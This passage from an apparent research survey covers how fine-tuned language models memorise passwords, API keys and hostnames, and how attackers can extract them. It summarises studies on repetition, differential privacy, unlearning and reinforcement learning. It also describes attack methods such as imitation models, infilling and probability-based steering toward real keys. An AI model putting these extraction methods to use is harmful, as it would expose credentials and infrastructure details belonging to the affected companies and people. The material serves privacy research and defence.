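They fine-tuned four models of one to two billion parameters with LoRA, three times each, making three passes over the data each time, so the model saw even a canary from the first group three times. They then gave each trained model the text before the value and checked whether its most probable answer contained the value.

| Model | 1× | 2× | 5× | 10× | 20× | 50× |
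|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

Each group contained different canaries, so the ones that were harder to memorise could by chance have ended up in the low-frequency groups. To rule this out, Noor and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 canaries at each of five frequencies. The model revealed none of them at one repetition, 36% at five, 90% at ten, 95% at 20 and 98% at 50. This is strong evidence that repetition itself causes the increase.

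Leakage depends heavily on the training settings, so the table doesn't establish that any model is safe up to ten or so repetitions. All four models in the table used the same learning rate, which sets how large each update is. In a second set of runs, Noor and colleagues chose settings separately for each model to get the best performance on ordinary tasks. Gemma-3-1B then revealed 94% of the canaries repeated ten times, instead of 1%, and about 30% of those in the first group, although this last figure varied a lot between runs. VaultGemma-1B's rate at ten repetitions rose from 0% to 96%. Google had trained VaultGemma from scratch with a formal privacy guarantee, but the guarantee covers only that original training and evidently doesn't carry over to fine-tuning. The second set of runs is probably the better guide, because a company would normally choose the settings that work best.

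Whether a model memorises a string also depends on the rest of the dataset. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, researchers at OpenAI planted four-digit codes in the fine-tuning data of GPT-OSS-20B, one of the company's open models. When every code appeared four times, the model typically ranked the correct code about 970th among the 10,000 possibilities. When the researchers added other codes that were repeated more often, the model typically ranked the correct code first, even for codes that appeared only four times. The frequent codes may teach the model to answer this type of question from memory, which would also help it recall the rarer ones. If so, a password that appears in only a few tickets is at greater risk in a dataset where many other passwords are repeated often.

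The password in ticket 20417 appears once, and extraction of strings that appeared once was rare under most settings. Keys in agent transcripts can appear much more often. In the coding-agent sessions described earlier, five real tokens appeared in 208 records, an average of about 42 records per token, which is close to the right-hand end of the table.

### What clipping and noise change

Noor and colleagues also tested two changes to the training method, clipping and DP-SGD. Clipping caps how much any one example can change the weights. DP-SGD also clips, then adds random noise to each update. It is the standard way to train with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. A number called epsilon sets the limit, and smaller values are stricter.

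Clipping alone had uneven effects. At ten repetitions, it cut extraction from 64.4% to 2.2% for LLaMA-3.2-1B and from 88.1% to 40.8% for Gemma-2-2B. At 50 repetitions, extraction was still 100% for both. Clipping hardly changed extraction from VaultGemma-1B at 50 repetitions, and extraction from Gemma-3-1B was higher with clipping (83.3%) than without it (61.7%). Limiting each example's influence on training seems to slow memorisation, but enough repetitions can offset the limit.

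With DP-SGD at an epsilon of 5, all 9,600 extraction attempts failed, across four models, three runs per model and every repetition frequency. Ten random samples per canary also recovered nothing. The result is more surprising at 50 repetitions than at one, because the guarantee applies to individual training examples and is much weaker for a value that appears in 50 of them. This is an experimental finding about these attacks, and a more persistent attacker might do better.

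The noise made the models less accurate on ordinary tasks, such as judging whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy on that task fell from 79% to 47% for LLaMA-3.2-1B and from 87% to 74% for Gemma-2-2B. VaultGemma-1B fell from 54% to 32%, which is what random guessing would achieve. With settings chosen for each model, the two other Gemma models lost only about eight percentage points, but LLaMA-3.2-1B did no better than before. Poor settings therefore explain only part of the loss.

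A company might avoid this drawback by removing only the vulnerable records, if it could identify them in advance. Noor and colleagues tested whether three common privacy scores could predict which canaries would later be extracted. The best score, based on the loss, ranked an extracted canary above an unextracted one 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. A membership-inference score called WBC did so only 54% of the time, even though in the separately tuned runs it distinguished trained canaries from untrained ones more than 96% of the time on several models. A score can therefore detect that a ticket influenced a model without reliably predicting whether the model will print the password in it.

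### Training on pairs of tickets and resolutions

When a company trains a model to write ticket resolutions and computes the loss only on the resolution, whether the model memorises a password depends on whether the password appears in the resolution or in the rest of the ticket.

*Unmasking the Secret Code* tested this by training GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions by topic. The researchers added an invented customer name and a four-digit reference to 64 of the questions, and the training answer had to include both. One version of these questions showed the reference, and the other showed "[redacted]" in its place. In both versions, the loss covered only the answer, and the researchers hid the reference during testing.

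When the question showed the reference, the model learned to copy it. Even after 64 appearances, it typically ranked the correct reference below about 4,350th out of 10,000, barely better than chance. When the question hid the reference, the model typically ranked it first after 16 appearances. A similar experiment with screenshots found an even larger gap: the model barely memorised a visible code after 128 appearances, but memorised a hidden one after four. When the answer is in the input, the model can lower its loss by copying, so storing the answer has no further benefit.

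Noor and colleagues also left the value out of each canary's input and required the model to produce it in the output. This is close to the worst case, and their percentages would probably be lower for secrets that the model could copy from the input.

For ticket 20417, the likely effects are as follows. The last row is an inference from the loss formula.

| Where the password appears | Tokens that count towards the loss | Likely effect |
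|---|---|---|
| Ticket and resolution | Resolution only | The model learns to copy, and memorises little |
| Resolution only | Resolution only | The model memorises it after a few repetitions |
| Ticket only | Resolution only | Training never asks for the password, so the risk should be low, but direct evidence is thin |
| Ticket, resolution or both | Everything | The first appearance can't be copied, so the model has to store it |

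A filter that masks passwords in the tickets but misses them in the resolutions could make matters worse, because it turns the first case into the second. Engineers write passwords into resolutions when, for example, they reset an account and tell the user the new password. Encoded passwords may fall between the two cases, because GPT-OSS-20B and other models memorised codes to an intermediate degree when the input contained them in a scrambled but reversible form.

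*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies the third case, in which sensitive data appears only in the input. The researchers split 26,306 discharge letters from a Munich hospital into training and test sets. The model had to read a letter and write the plan for follow-up care, and they masked names and other personal details in the plans. They also trained models to sort synthetic financial documents and to extract facts from 2,553 pathology reports. Most experiments fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with a form of LoRA for 10 to 25 passes through the data.

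Szep and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving the model the 50 tokens before a patient's or doctor's name and checking whether it continued with the name. In a stronger version of the test, they also supplied the name's first letter. Fine-tuning raised the probability that the model assigned to the names. They conclude that models memorise personal data even when it appears only in the input and is irrelevant to the task.

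Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. On the discharge letters, the basic attack recovered one name before fine-tuning and one after it. With the first letter supplied, the count rose from 25 to an average of 46 over five runs, which varied widely. A looser measure counted any name from the dataset, even if it was the wrong one for that letter. When told that the task was data recovery, the original model, which had never seen the letters, produced 45,637 such matches and the fine-tuned model produced 46,186, so this measure mostly counts ordinary German names that any model could produce. Across all types of personal data, the basic attack recovered fewer items after fine-tuning (1,378) than before it (2,148), mainly because the model stopped guessing postcodes.

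A comparison with a second model, fine-tuned on different letters from the same hospital, would distinguish memorisation from learning how such letters usually continue. Szep and colleagues also do not state whether the loss covered the letters or only the plans, and their training software can do either. If the loss covered the letters, the names were training targets, and the experiment belongs in the last row of the table. The study therefore gives good reason to test for leaks of input-only data, but it does not show how much a model memorises when its loss covers only the resolution.

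### Four countermeasures compared

Szep and colleagues compared four ways to reduce the leakage: training with differential privacy, unlearning, regularisation and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain data. They used UnDial, which trains the model to give chosen names a lower probability. Regularisation penalises the names in the same way, but during the original training. DPO trains the model to prefer one text in each pair over the other, in this case the text with masked names over the one with real names.

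The table gives the results of single runs of Llama 3.2 1B on the discharge letters. A higher task score means better follow-up plans.

| Training | Task score | Correct names, first letter supplied | Correct names, 32 random attempts per prompt | Any name from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.523 | 25 | 82 | 1,940 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.715 | 91 | 71 | 1,604 |
| Differential privacy (epsilon 6) | 0.699 | 30 | 91 | 161 |
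| Unlearning | 0.673 | 31 | 43 | 1,587 |
| Regularisation | 0.677 | 6,841 | Not reported | 5,388 |
| DPO | 0.708 | 31 | 42 | 1,163 |

Regularisation failed badly. The model had to learn to predict the text and avoid predicting parts of it at the same time, and it ended up repeating a fairly small set of names. Each of the other three methods did best on some measure. Differential privacy was the most consistent across repeated runs of this small model, and it reduced accuracy much less than in the experiments of Noor and colleagues. DPO worked better on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. With the first letter supplied, DPO cut the number of correct names from 48 to 3, while differential privacy made no difference.

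Szep and colleagues find it disappointing that even the best methods removed only about 40% of direct memorisation, but that figure seems to understate how well they worked. The model produced 25 correct names before it had seen any of the letters. After fine-tuning the average was 46, and with differential privacy it was 27. Differential privacy therefore removed most of what fine-tuning had added, and the remaining correct names were largely ones a model can guess anyway.

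Combining methods did not give the benefits of both. A model trained with differential privacy and then with DPO produced even more correct names under random sampling (107) than a model trained with either method alone. Unlearning and DPO also need a list of sensitive passages, and a company that could list every password in its tickets could delete them before training instead.

### Frequency, size and settings

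Szep and colleagues report that repetition predicts memorisation poorly, which seems to contradict Noor and colleagues. In the discharge letters, the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Letterhead names were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold.

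The two results are consistent if memorisation depends as much on the context in which a value appears as on how often it appears. Noor and colleagues repeated the whole example, so each repetition strengthened the link between the same text and the same value, whereas a surgeon's name appears after many different sentences, and each appearance strengthens a different link. In operational data, a password that several engineers paste in the same database command would then be more likely to be memorised than one that appears equally often in unrelated sentences, although no study here has tested that directly.

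Larger models generally memorise more, but the effect varies. Before any fine-tuning, the basic attack on the discharge letters recovered 1 name from the 1-billion-parameter Llama, 6 from the 3-billion and 13 from the 8-billion. These models had not seen the letters, so the increase reflects better guessing. Fine-tuning did not consistently raise the count for models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The evidence from code is clearer. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after training on particular functions, and found 20–70% more memorised program logic in a 32-billion-parameter model than in its 7-billion-parameter counterpart.

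Training fewer weights is not a dependable defence. Savine found that memorisation rises with LoRA's rank, which sets the size of the added matrices, although the increase levels off at higher ranks. Szep and colleagues raised the rank from 8 to 64, giving the model eight times as many trainable weights. Under random sampling, the model still produced 849 names in total, but the number of different names rose from 165 to 199. Savine also found stronger memorisation when LoRA adapted the attention matrices that determine what information earlier tokens contribute to a prediction than when it adapted those that determine which earlier tokens influence it.

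More passes over the data should have much the same effect as more copies of a record, since the model is trained on each record again in every pass, but Noor and colleagues did not vary the two separately. When a record appears in the training run also affects how well the model retains it.

The fine-tuning task affects how much a model memorises, but it is hard to say how. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, found large differences between tasks, with more memorisation in summarisation and dialogue than in classification. That would put models that write resolutions or incident summaries at higher risk than classifiers. Szep and colleagues found the most personal data in the output of their document classifier, but that dataset consisted of synthetic documents with common invented names, and the model produced almost as many of these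 names before fine-tuning. Training a model to answer in a fixed structure changed the number of leaked names by at most one.

### Reinforcement learning

Models appear to memorise much less of the training text during reinforcement learning than during ordinary fine-tuning. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) tracked the same data through the three stages of training on users' ratings: fine-tuning, training a reward model to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning.

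The study used 6,554 synthetic Python programs, some with file paths containing made-up names, such as a folder for "MeganCollins". It counted a program as memorised if the model continued it almost exactly and a control model that had not trained on it did not. After direct fine-tuning, the main model, Google's Gemini Nano-1, memorised 17.6% of the programs in one test set. When the programs were used to train the reward model instead, the main model memorised 0.9%. For the file paths, the figures were 50% and 0%.

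The difference follows from what each stage trains the model to predict. Fine-tuning computes a loss on every token of the recorded text. In the last stage, the main model never receives the recorded completion, and the reward model gives it only a single number for each attempt, which can hardly encode a file path. The prompts posed little risk, as the model memorised fewer than 0.5% of them after 70 passes.

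Developers can skip the reward model and train directly on rated answers, using a method such as DPO. Pappu and colleagues tested a related method, IPO, on two Gemma models, which memorised 18.2% and 19.5% of the programs but only 0.6% of the file paths in both cases. A company that collects thumbs-up ratings on its support chatbot's answers therefore faces quite different risks depending on whether it trains the chatbot on them directly or uses them to train a reward model.

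Reinforcement learning also does not reliably erase what a model memorised earlier. Of the 319 programs memorised in fine-tuning, 43–47% were still memorised afterwards. How often the model still produced the file paths depended on the strength of a penalty that developers use to keep the new model close to the old one. The rate stayed at 54.8% of cases with a strong penalty and fell to 12.6% with a weak one.

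Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, make a similar argument about documents that a model reads while it answers. In their view, tests for memorised text don't work after reinforcement learning, because this training mainly changes a model's style rather than the facts it retains. They therefore tested for a change of style. When the feedback rewarded an unusual style of answer for documents with a certain marker, they could identify about two-thirds of the models trained on those documents, with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

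*Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025), however, provides some evidence that models can memorise prompts used in reinforcement learning. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning on public mathematics problems, produced some of those problems word for word. The probability it assigned to many of the problems rose after this training, in some cases from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. The original model may already have seen some of the problems, and a better grasp of how such problems are phrased would also raise their probability. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that prompts used in reinforcement learning are safe.

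Further training can also make secrets a model has already memorised easier to extract, without adding new ones. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested models on 200 email addresses from the energy company Enron, whose staff emails are public and appear to have been in many models' original training data. They excluded addresses that could be guessed from the person's name. They then rewarded the models for correct answers to 1,052 factual questions unrelated to email. The share of addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 revealed rose from 15.5% to 37.0%, and the two smaller models also revealed more. Checks with 100 invented addresses ruled out lucky guesses.

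The models' refusal rates and general knowledge changed little, so the usual checks before a release would probably miss the leaks. A company could fine-tune a model on its tickets, find no leaks, train it further on harmless questions to improve its reasoning, and release a version that does leak. Zhang and Mireshghallah tested only email addresses from one company, so it's not clear how often this would happen with passwords.

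### What should carry over to logs

None of these studies trained a model on production logs. Szep and colleagues came closest to testing secrets, using synthetic financial documents that contained passwords, API keys and IP addresses. They grouped these under "other", and the attack recovered 342 items from that category before fine-tuning and 295 after.

The same mechanism should apply to logs, because the loss is calculated the same way for a log line as for any other text. Repetition should matter too, and some values in logs repeat far more than 50 times. A server may write its hostname in the same position in every one of millions of lines, so a model trained on unfiltered logs will very likely learn it. Removing duplicate lines before training would reduce this, but only if the software counts lines as duplicates even when their timestamps differ.

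It's less clear whether the model would link a hostname to anything useful. In a log, hundreds of hostnames may follow the same few words, so the model would learn which names exist and produce them at random. That may be enough for an attacker who wants a map of the network. A password, however, is useful mainly with the right machine and username.

The exact percentages should not carry over to other setups. Noor and colleagues used short values, models of up to two billion parameters and LoRA, and changing only the settings moved some results from 0% to 96%. An access key can be 30 tokens long. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.9, it reproduces the whole key only 4% of the time, far less often than the six-token password in ticket 20417. But length alone does not prevent memorisation, since the models in the screenshot experiment memorised codes with eight random letters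 and digits after a handful of appearances.

The risk that a model memorises a key from an agent transcript could depend heavily on where the training software cuts the transcript, though nobody seems to have tested this. Once a key has appeared, the model can predict every later appearance by copying, so 40 repetitions within one session may cause little more memorisation than one. But training software often cuts long transcripts into pieces. At the key's first appearance in each piece, the model has no earlier copy to use and has to store the key.

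A model can also leak configuration details in different words. Meeus and colleagues gave code models the beginning of a function from their training data, then compared how the original function and the model's version behaved on the same inputs. Depending on the model and dataset, the models reproduced the behaviour of 0.3–3.4% of functions with meaningful logic in rewritten code, while an earlier version of the model without that training did not reproduce them. Comparing the text would have missed over 90% of the functions that behaved the same. By analogy, a model trained on incident reports might reveal to an outsider that a payment service stops checking for fraud when its queue is full, without repeating any sentence from the reports. Searching the model's output for known passwords and hostnames would not detect this leak.

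## Can someone who only has access to the model get the content out?

Someone who can only send questions to a model can sometimes recover secrets from its training data. But in most experiments, the attacker already knew something about the secret, such as its format or the text around it. The risk therefore depends on who the attacker is.

### Who the attacker might be

A chat user sees only the text the model writes. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Someone with a copy of the weights can calculate the probability of any text, run unlimited queries without anyone noticing, and alter the model.

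Attackers also differ in what they know beforehand. Some know nothing about the data. Others know the format of a secret, for example that Google's API keys begin with the same few letters and have a fixed length. The best-informed attackers know the text that came before the secret in the training data.

| Person | Access | Likely prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Employee outside the team that owns the data | Chat | Naming schemes, ticket templates, often the usual wording around a password |
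| Customer of the same software vendor | Chat, sometimes token probabilities | Public key formats and sample code |
| Someone holding a copied model | Weights | Possibly nothing, or whatever they copied along with the model |
| Someone with a redacted copy of the tickets | Chat | The text on both sides of each secret |

An employee is best placed to get the password in ticket 20417 and use it. She has seen how colleagues write database commands, and she can reach the database from inside the company's network. A customer of the same vendor doesn't know the hostname or the username, and probably can't reach the database. A thief with the weights has the most access to the model but may not know what to ask for.

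Token probabilities can reveal a secret that the model would almost never write. In OpenAI's experiment, the secret four-digit codes typically ranked about 970th by probability, so a chat user would have little chance of seeing them. Someone who could read the probabilities could try codes in the model's order and would typically need about 970 attempts to find the right one, instead of about 5,000 by guessing at random.

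### From GPT-2 to current models

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini and colleagues attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They generated a large amount of text and used the model's token probabilities to pick out passages it had probably memorised. They recovered hundreds of training passages word for word, including some that contained personal data. The attack required access to these probabilities but no prior knowledge of the passages.

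*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2023) showed that someone with only chat access could extract training data from ChatGPT. Chatbots had seemed safer because their developers train them to answer questions rather than continue arbitrary text. But a repetitive task could make ChatGPT stop responding conversationally and produce text that was mostly nonsense, with a small part copied from its training data. Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200 in queries. The attack required no prior knowledge, but the attacker couldn't choose which passages to recover.

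Models that write code leak in similar ways. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* found over 40,125 memorised snippets in 20,000 outputs from one such model. *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier researchers got GitHub Copilot to generate 2,702 hard-coded credentials and Amazon's CodeWhisperer to generate 129, though such output can include invented credentials.

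The repetitive task no longer works well. Ko, Billa and colleagues tried it on six open models in *Retracing the Past* (November 2025) and got an exact copy of training text in at most 0.2% of outputs. They had noticed that a model tends to become very uncertain about the next token just before it produces memorised text, so they used the weights to construct meaningless inputs that kept the model uncertain, and collected 500 outputs from each model.

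| Model | Outputs with an exact 50-token copy | Outputs with a 50-token copy, up to ten tokens wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 22.2% | 27.0% |
| Llama 1 65B | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| OLMo 7B | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3-Instruct 70B | 6.0% | 18.8% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.1-Instruct 8B | 2.8% | 10.6% |

The last three are chat models, and Ko and colleagues had to fine-tune them further to reach these rates. Someone with a copy of the model could do the same, but an ordinary chat user could not.

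The percentages are shares of outputs and don't measure how much of the training data an attacker could recover. The copied text may also be unlike anything in a ticket. One copied passage is Psalm 23, which presumably appears on thousands of web pages. The researchers identified copies by searching public collections of training text, so they would have missed a memorised passage from a private source. An attacker who stole a company's model would likewise have no public copy of the tickets to check its outputs against.

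### Knowing the text around the secret

An attacker who knows the text that came before a secret can prompt the model with it to target the secret directly. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2025) measured how much this helps. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of the code model StarCoder2 on 20,000 Java files, with three passes over the files. They gave each model the beginning of a passage from those files and counted how often its most probable continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly.

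Given the preceding 100 tokens, the largest model completed 61% of the passages that appeared more than three times, and this rose to 89% with 250 tokens. Before it was fine-tuned on these passages, the model could already complete about 30% and 41% of them respectively, because Java code is repetitive and many of the passages were standard licence texts. Fine-tuning added 31 percentage points with the shorter context and 47 with the longer one.

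For passages that appeared only once, the three models succeeded 4.9% to 7.5% of the time, compared with about 2% before fine-tuning. These rates are probably the more relevant ones for the password in ticket 20417, which also appears once. However, reproducing six tokens of a random password is a different task from reproducing 50 tokens of Java.

Fine-tuning also made the original training data harder to extract. With 250 tokens of context, the success rate for extracting that data from the largest model fell from 54.9% to 23.5%. A company that fine-tunes a public model may therefore reduce leaks of other people's code while adding leaks of its own code.

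Some attackers also know the text that came after the secret. Wang and Asokan (*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, 2026) tested this on diffusion language models, which can fill in gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. They fine-tuned the models on 10,000 Enron emails, then gave them emails in which only the addresses or phone numbers were missing. The models recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as much personal data as when given only the text before the gap.

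One of the diffusion models recovered 40.5% of the email addresses this way. An ordinary model of similar size recovered 35.9% from the preceding text alone, and did better than the diffusion model when the attack also used the following text. Companies sometimes give redacted records to contractors, courts or regulators. If a company trains a model on the full tickets and shares the redacted ones, the recipients get almost everything they need to prompt the model for the missing parts.

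### Passwords in customer-support data

In *Leaking LoRa*, Marinelli and Eckhoff (2025) ran an experiment that closely resembled a company training a support chatbot on its own tickets. They inserted the first 200 passwords from RockYou, a widely used list of common passwords, into a public set of customer requests and staff replies, as if customers had typed them. Each password followed the same short phrase, in which the customer states a credential.

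They fine-tuned Meta's 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model on this data with LoRA, then gave it the phrase and checked which passwords it produced. They recovered 37 of the 200 (18.5%). The attack needed only the phrase and the model's text output. A customer who had used the support service could plausibly guess such a phrase.

Marinelli and Eckhoff deliberately made memorisation likely by training on the data 200 times and increasing the strength of the LoRA updates. Few companies would train for that long on so little data. Even so, the model did not output most of the 200 passwords, perhaps because they all followed the same phrase, and that phrase did not indicate which password should come next.

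It is also unclear how many of the 37 recovered passwords came from the fine-tuning. They tended to be the simpler ones, and the most common passwords include runs of consecutive digits, which a model could produce without having seen the support data. Marinelli and Eckhoff did not report how many passwords the model produced before fine-tuning. They also say that they took the most probable continuation of a fixed phrase, but do not explain how this gave 37 different answers.

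After the attack, editing the weights of one layer to remove the passwords reduced the number recovered to zero, but it also reduced the model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text from 40% to 10%. A gentler edit reduced accuracy only to 32% but left five passwords recoverable.

A password recovered this way would not come with a name, so an attacker would still need to find out whose it is. With ticket 20417, the attacker would already know, because the text that leads to the password includes the hostname and username.

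### API keys from text output alone

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, tested long random keys, which are much harder to guess than common passwords. They created 100 working keys for each of five services: DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI, OpenRouter and Stripe. They placed each key in a different piece of code that uses the service, and fine-tuned three models on this code with LoRA. The loss covered all of the code, including the keys.

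The attacker in this experiment saw only the models' text output but knew the format of each service's keys. Zhao and colleagues first collected answers from the target model. They then trained a second model to imitate those answers and searched for keys mostly in that model, because an attacker can read its probabilities. The company running the target also sees fewer suspicious queries this way. Finally, they discarded candidates that did not look like real keys.

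The table shows how many of the 100 keys were recovered, using the same type of imitating model throughout. The last column gives the average when the target's most probable answer was taken.

| Fine-tuned model | DeepSeek | Google | OpenAI | OpenRouter | Stripe (test keys) | Average | Average, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 57 | 62 | 6 | 45 | 5 | 35.0 | 28.0 |
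| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 45 | 56 | 13 | 39 | 20 | 34.6 | 30.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 54 | 65 | 17 | 51 | 60 | 49.4 | 44.2 |

On average, the elaborate method recovered five to seven more keys than asking directly. An unskilled attacker could therefore have obtained most of the same keys, so most of the danger came from what the models had memorised.

Key length probably explains part of the difference between services, because a longer key gives the model more chances to make a mistake. But length can't explain everything, because the number of Stripe keys ranged from 5 to 60 across models, even though the keys were all the same length.

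The experiment favoured the attacker. Each training set had only 100 examples, all containing a key, whereas a company's tickets would contain a few secrets among thousands of ordinary records. The prompts also appear to have been altered copies of the training code. A customer of the same vendor would have to start from public sample code, which might be less similar to it.

The prompts did not have to use the exact wording, however. Of the candidate DeepSeek keys, 22.6% were real when the prompts were slightly altered and 16.8% when they were heavily altered. For OpenAI, OpenRouter and Stripe keys, the amount of alteration made almost no difference. An attacker who knows roughly what kind of code surrounds a key may therefore do nearly as well as one who knows the exact text.

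### Keys from commercial models

Zhao and colleagues also tried their method on three models they had not trained. Qwen3-27B produced two DeepSeek keys and one Google key, GPT-Codex 5.3 produced one DeepSeek key, and Claude Haiku 4.5 produced two. The researchers found each key in public code on GitHub. For ethical reasons, they did not try to use the keys.

The matches are good evidence of memorisation, since a model would practically never produce someone's 35-character key by chance. They also show that the developers' safeguards did not stop the models from printing keys. But the keys were already public on GitHub, where an attacker could have found them more easily, and nobody knows whether they still worked. Some keys may have been in many files, because programmers copy each other's code, in which case the models would have been trained on them repeatedly.

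The result therefore concerns public code and doesn't show that these models have memorised private tickets or transcripts. The method could not have shown this, because if a model had printed a key from a private log, the GitHub search would have found nothing, and the researchers could have distinguished the key from an invented one only by trying it.

Still, the experiment makes leaks of private data more plausible. The models memorised keys from public code because their developers trained them on it. If a developer trained a model on private records in which a key appeared equally often and in similar contexts, the model should memorise that key too, and the same safeguards would probably fail again. No experiment has measured how often this happens in commercial models.

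### Telling real secrets from invented ones

A model can write a convincing key that never existed. A service's keys share a beginning, a length and a set of allowed characters, and a model learns this pattern from many examples. When code needs a key and the model has not memorised a particular one, the most probable continuation is usually the standard beginning followed by random-looking letters and digits. The same thing happens with passwords and ticket numbers.

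Nie and colleagues found that token probabilities can help separate real keys from invented ones. They gave StarCoder2-15B the beginnings of code files from public repositories and had it fill in the missing keys. They checked which keys were real by connecting to the service or searching GitHub, then compared 311 real keys with 311 invented ones. For real Google keys, the first few tokens usually had low probabilities, but by about the tenth the model gave almost every token a probability above 0.9. For invented keys, the probabilities remained scattered.

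A likely explanation is that the model has memorised several keys that could follow the same code. At first its probabilities are spread across these keys, but after a few characters only one still fits. An invented key has no memorised continuation, so the probabilities stay spread out throughout. Some invented keys also become repetitive, which makes them easy to recognise even without the probabilities.

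Nie and colleagues used these differences to steer five open models towards real keys. With 1,200 prompts per model, they obtained 2,684 plausible keys, of which 1,076 were real. Taking the most probable sequences without this steering gave 845 real keys. The largest group was Stripe test keys, which matter less than keys for live payments. The attack also required the preceding lines of code and control over how the model chose each token, so it suits someone who has the weights and a good idea of what to look for.

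A chat user has to rely on weaker evidence, such as the format. In Zhao and colleagues' controlled experiment, about 24% of the plausible Google keys and about 2% of the plausible OpenAI keys were real. An attacker would therefore have to try about four candidates to find a working Google key and about 42 to find a working OpenAI key.

Asking repeatedly gives an attacker more chances to extract a secret but also produces more false candidates. Suppose a model gives each of the six tokens in the password of ticket 20417 a probability of 0.5. It writes the whole password once in 64 attempts on average, and someone who asks 100 times has a 79% chance of seeing it at least once. But almost all the other answers are wrong passwords that look equally plausible.

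How much this protects a secret depends on how easily an attacker can test it. Anyone on the internet can test a cloud service's key within seconds, so a few dozen invented keys are only a small obstacle, although the service may notice the failed attempts. The password in ticket 20417 is better protected, because the database accepts connections only from inside the company and may lock the account after several failures.

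A company therefore can't dismiss a leak just because most keys the model produces are fake, and it shouldn't assume that every realistic key came from its records. Unlike an outsider, it can check any key against the secrets it uses.

### Hostnames, addresses and configuration

Infrastructure details tend to be shorter and more predictable than keys, so they should be easier to recover. Yang, Velasco and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Understanding Privacy Risks in Code Models Through Training Dynamics*. They collected 9,000 public Java files, each containing a real sensitive value, and fine-tuned six code models on most of the files for ten passes. They then removed each value and about 50 tokens around it, gave the models part of the remaining text, and checked whether the output contained the value. The percentages below combine the results for all six models.

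| Type of value | Recovered in 7,200 attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Username | 537 | 7.5% |
| Personal name | 387 | 5.4% |
| IP address | 386 | 5.4% |
| Email address | 360 | 5.0% |
| Password | 235 | 3.3% |
| Key | 169 | 2.3% |

Every model revealed more IP addresses than keys or passwords. During training, the models gave at least 66% of the keys an average probability below 0.1 over the ten passes, compared with fewer than 1% of the IP addresses. A minority of keys averaged above 0.8, so although most keys are hard to memorise, a model that does memorise one may reproduce it very reliably.

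The attack assumes the attacker knows most of the surrounding file. The models may also have memorised some of the values before fine-tuning, since the files came from a collection commonly used to train code models. Usernames may have leaked most often partly because they also appeared elsewhere in the same file, and the model could copy them from there.

*PrivCode* (2025) tested artificial values instead and found a somewhat different order. Email addresses, IP addresses and passwords leaked more than names and usernames, which the researchers attribute to their distinctive formats. The average number of IP address leaks rose from zero at five repetitions to about 26 at ten. In a similar test, *PrivCode++* (2026) planted values ten times in the training code and found leak rates from 40% to 100%, depending on the model. IP addresses leaked easily in these studies, but the order of the other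 types seems to depend on how often the values appear and what surrounds them.

None of these experiments tested hostnames or whole configuration files. The closest evidence comes from Salerno and colleagues, who sorted their test passages by content. After fine-tuning, the largest model reproduced 55% of the passages that mainly held data, such as lists of names and values, and 39% of those containing ordinary program logic. Configuration files resemble the data passages. Ko and colleagues also noticed that their models often reproduced highly structured text, including descriptions of software packages.

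Predictable names also mean that some attackers gain little from the model. An employee who knows that `db-inv-03` exists can guess `db-inv-04` without the model. An outsider learns more, because the naming scheme is new to them.

### Partial and paraphrased answers

Most of these studies count a leak only when the model reproduces the exact value. This makes sense for keys, because a service rejects a key with one wrong character. For infrastructure details, as for the rewritten code functions described earlier, this test can miss leaks that matter. An assistant might explain that invoicing connects to `db-inv-03` with the account `svc_invoice`, and that connections time out when the shared pool is full. An intruder could learn from this which machine to look for and which account to try, even if the wording doesn't match ticket 20417. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about IP addresses,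 arguing that knowing where a database is can greatly reduce the work of breaking in.

A search for exact copies can also miss most of the copying. For Llama 3-Instruct 70B, Ko and colleagues found exact 50-token copies in 6.0% of outputs, but copies with up to ten wrong tokens in 18.8%. Ten wrong tokens would usually make a key useless, but a description of a network could remain just as useful.

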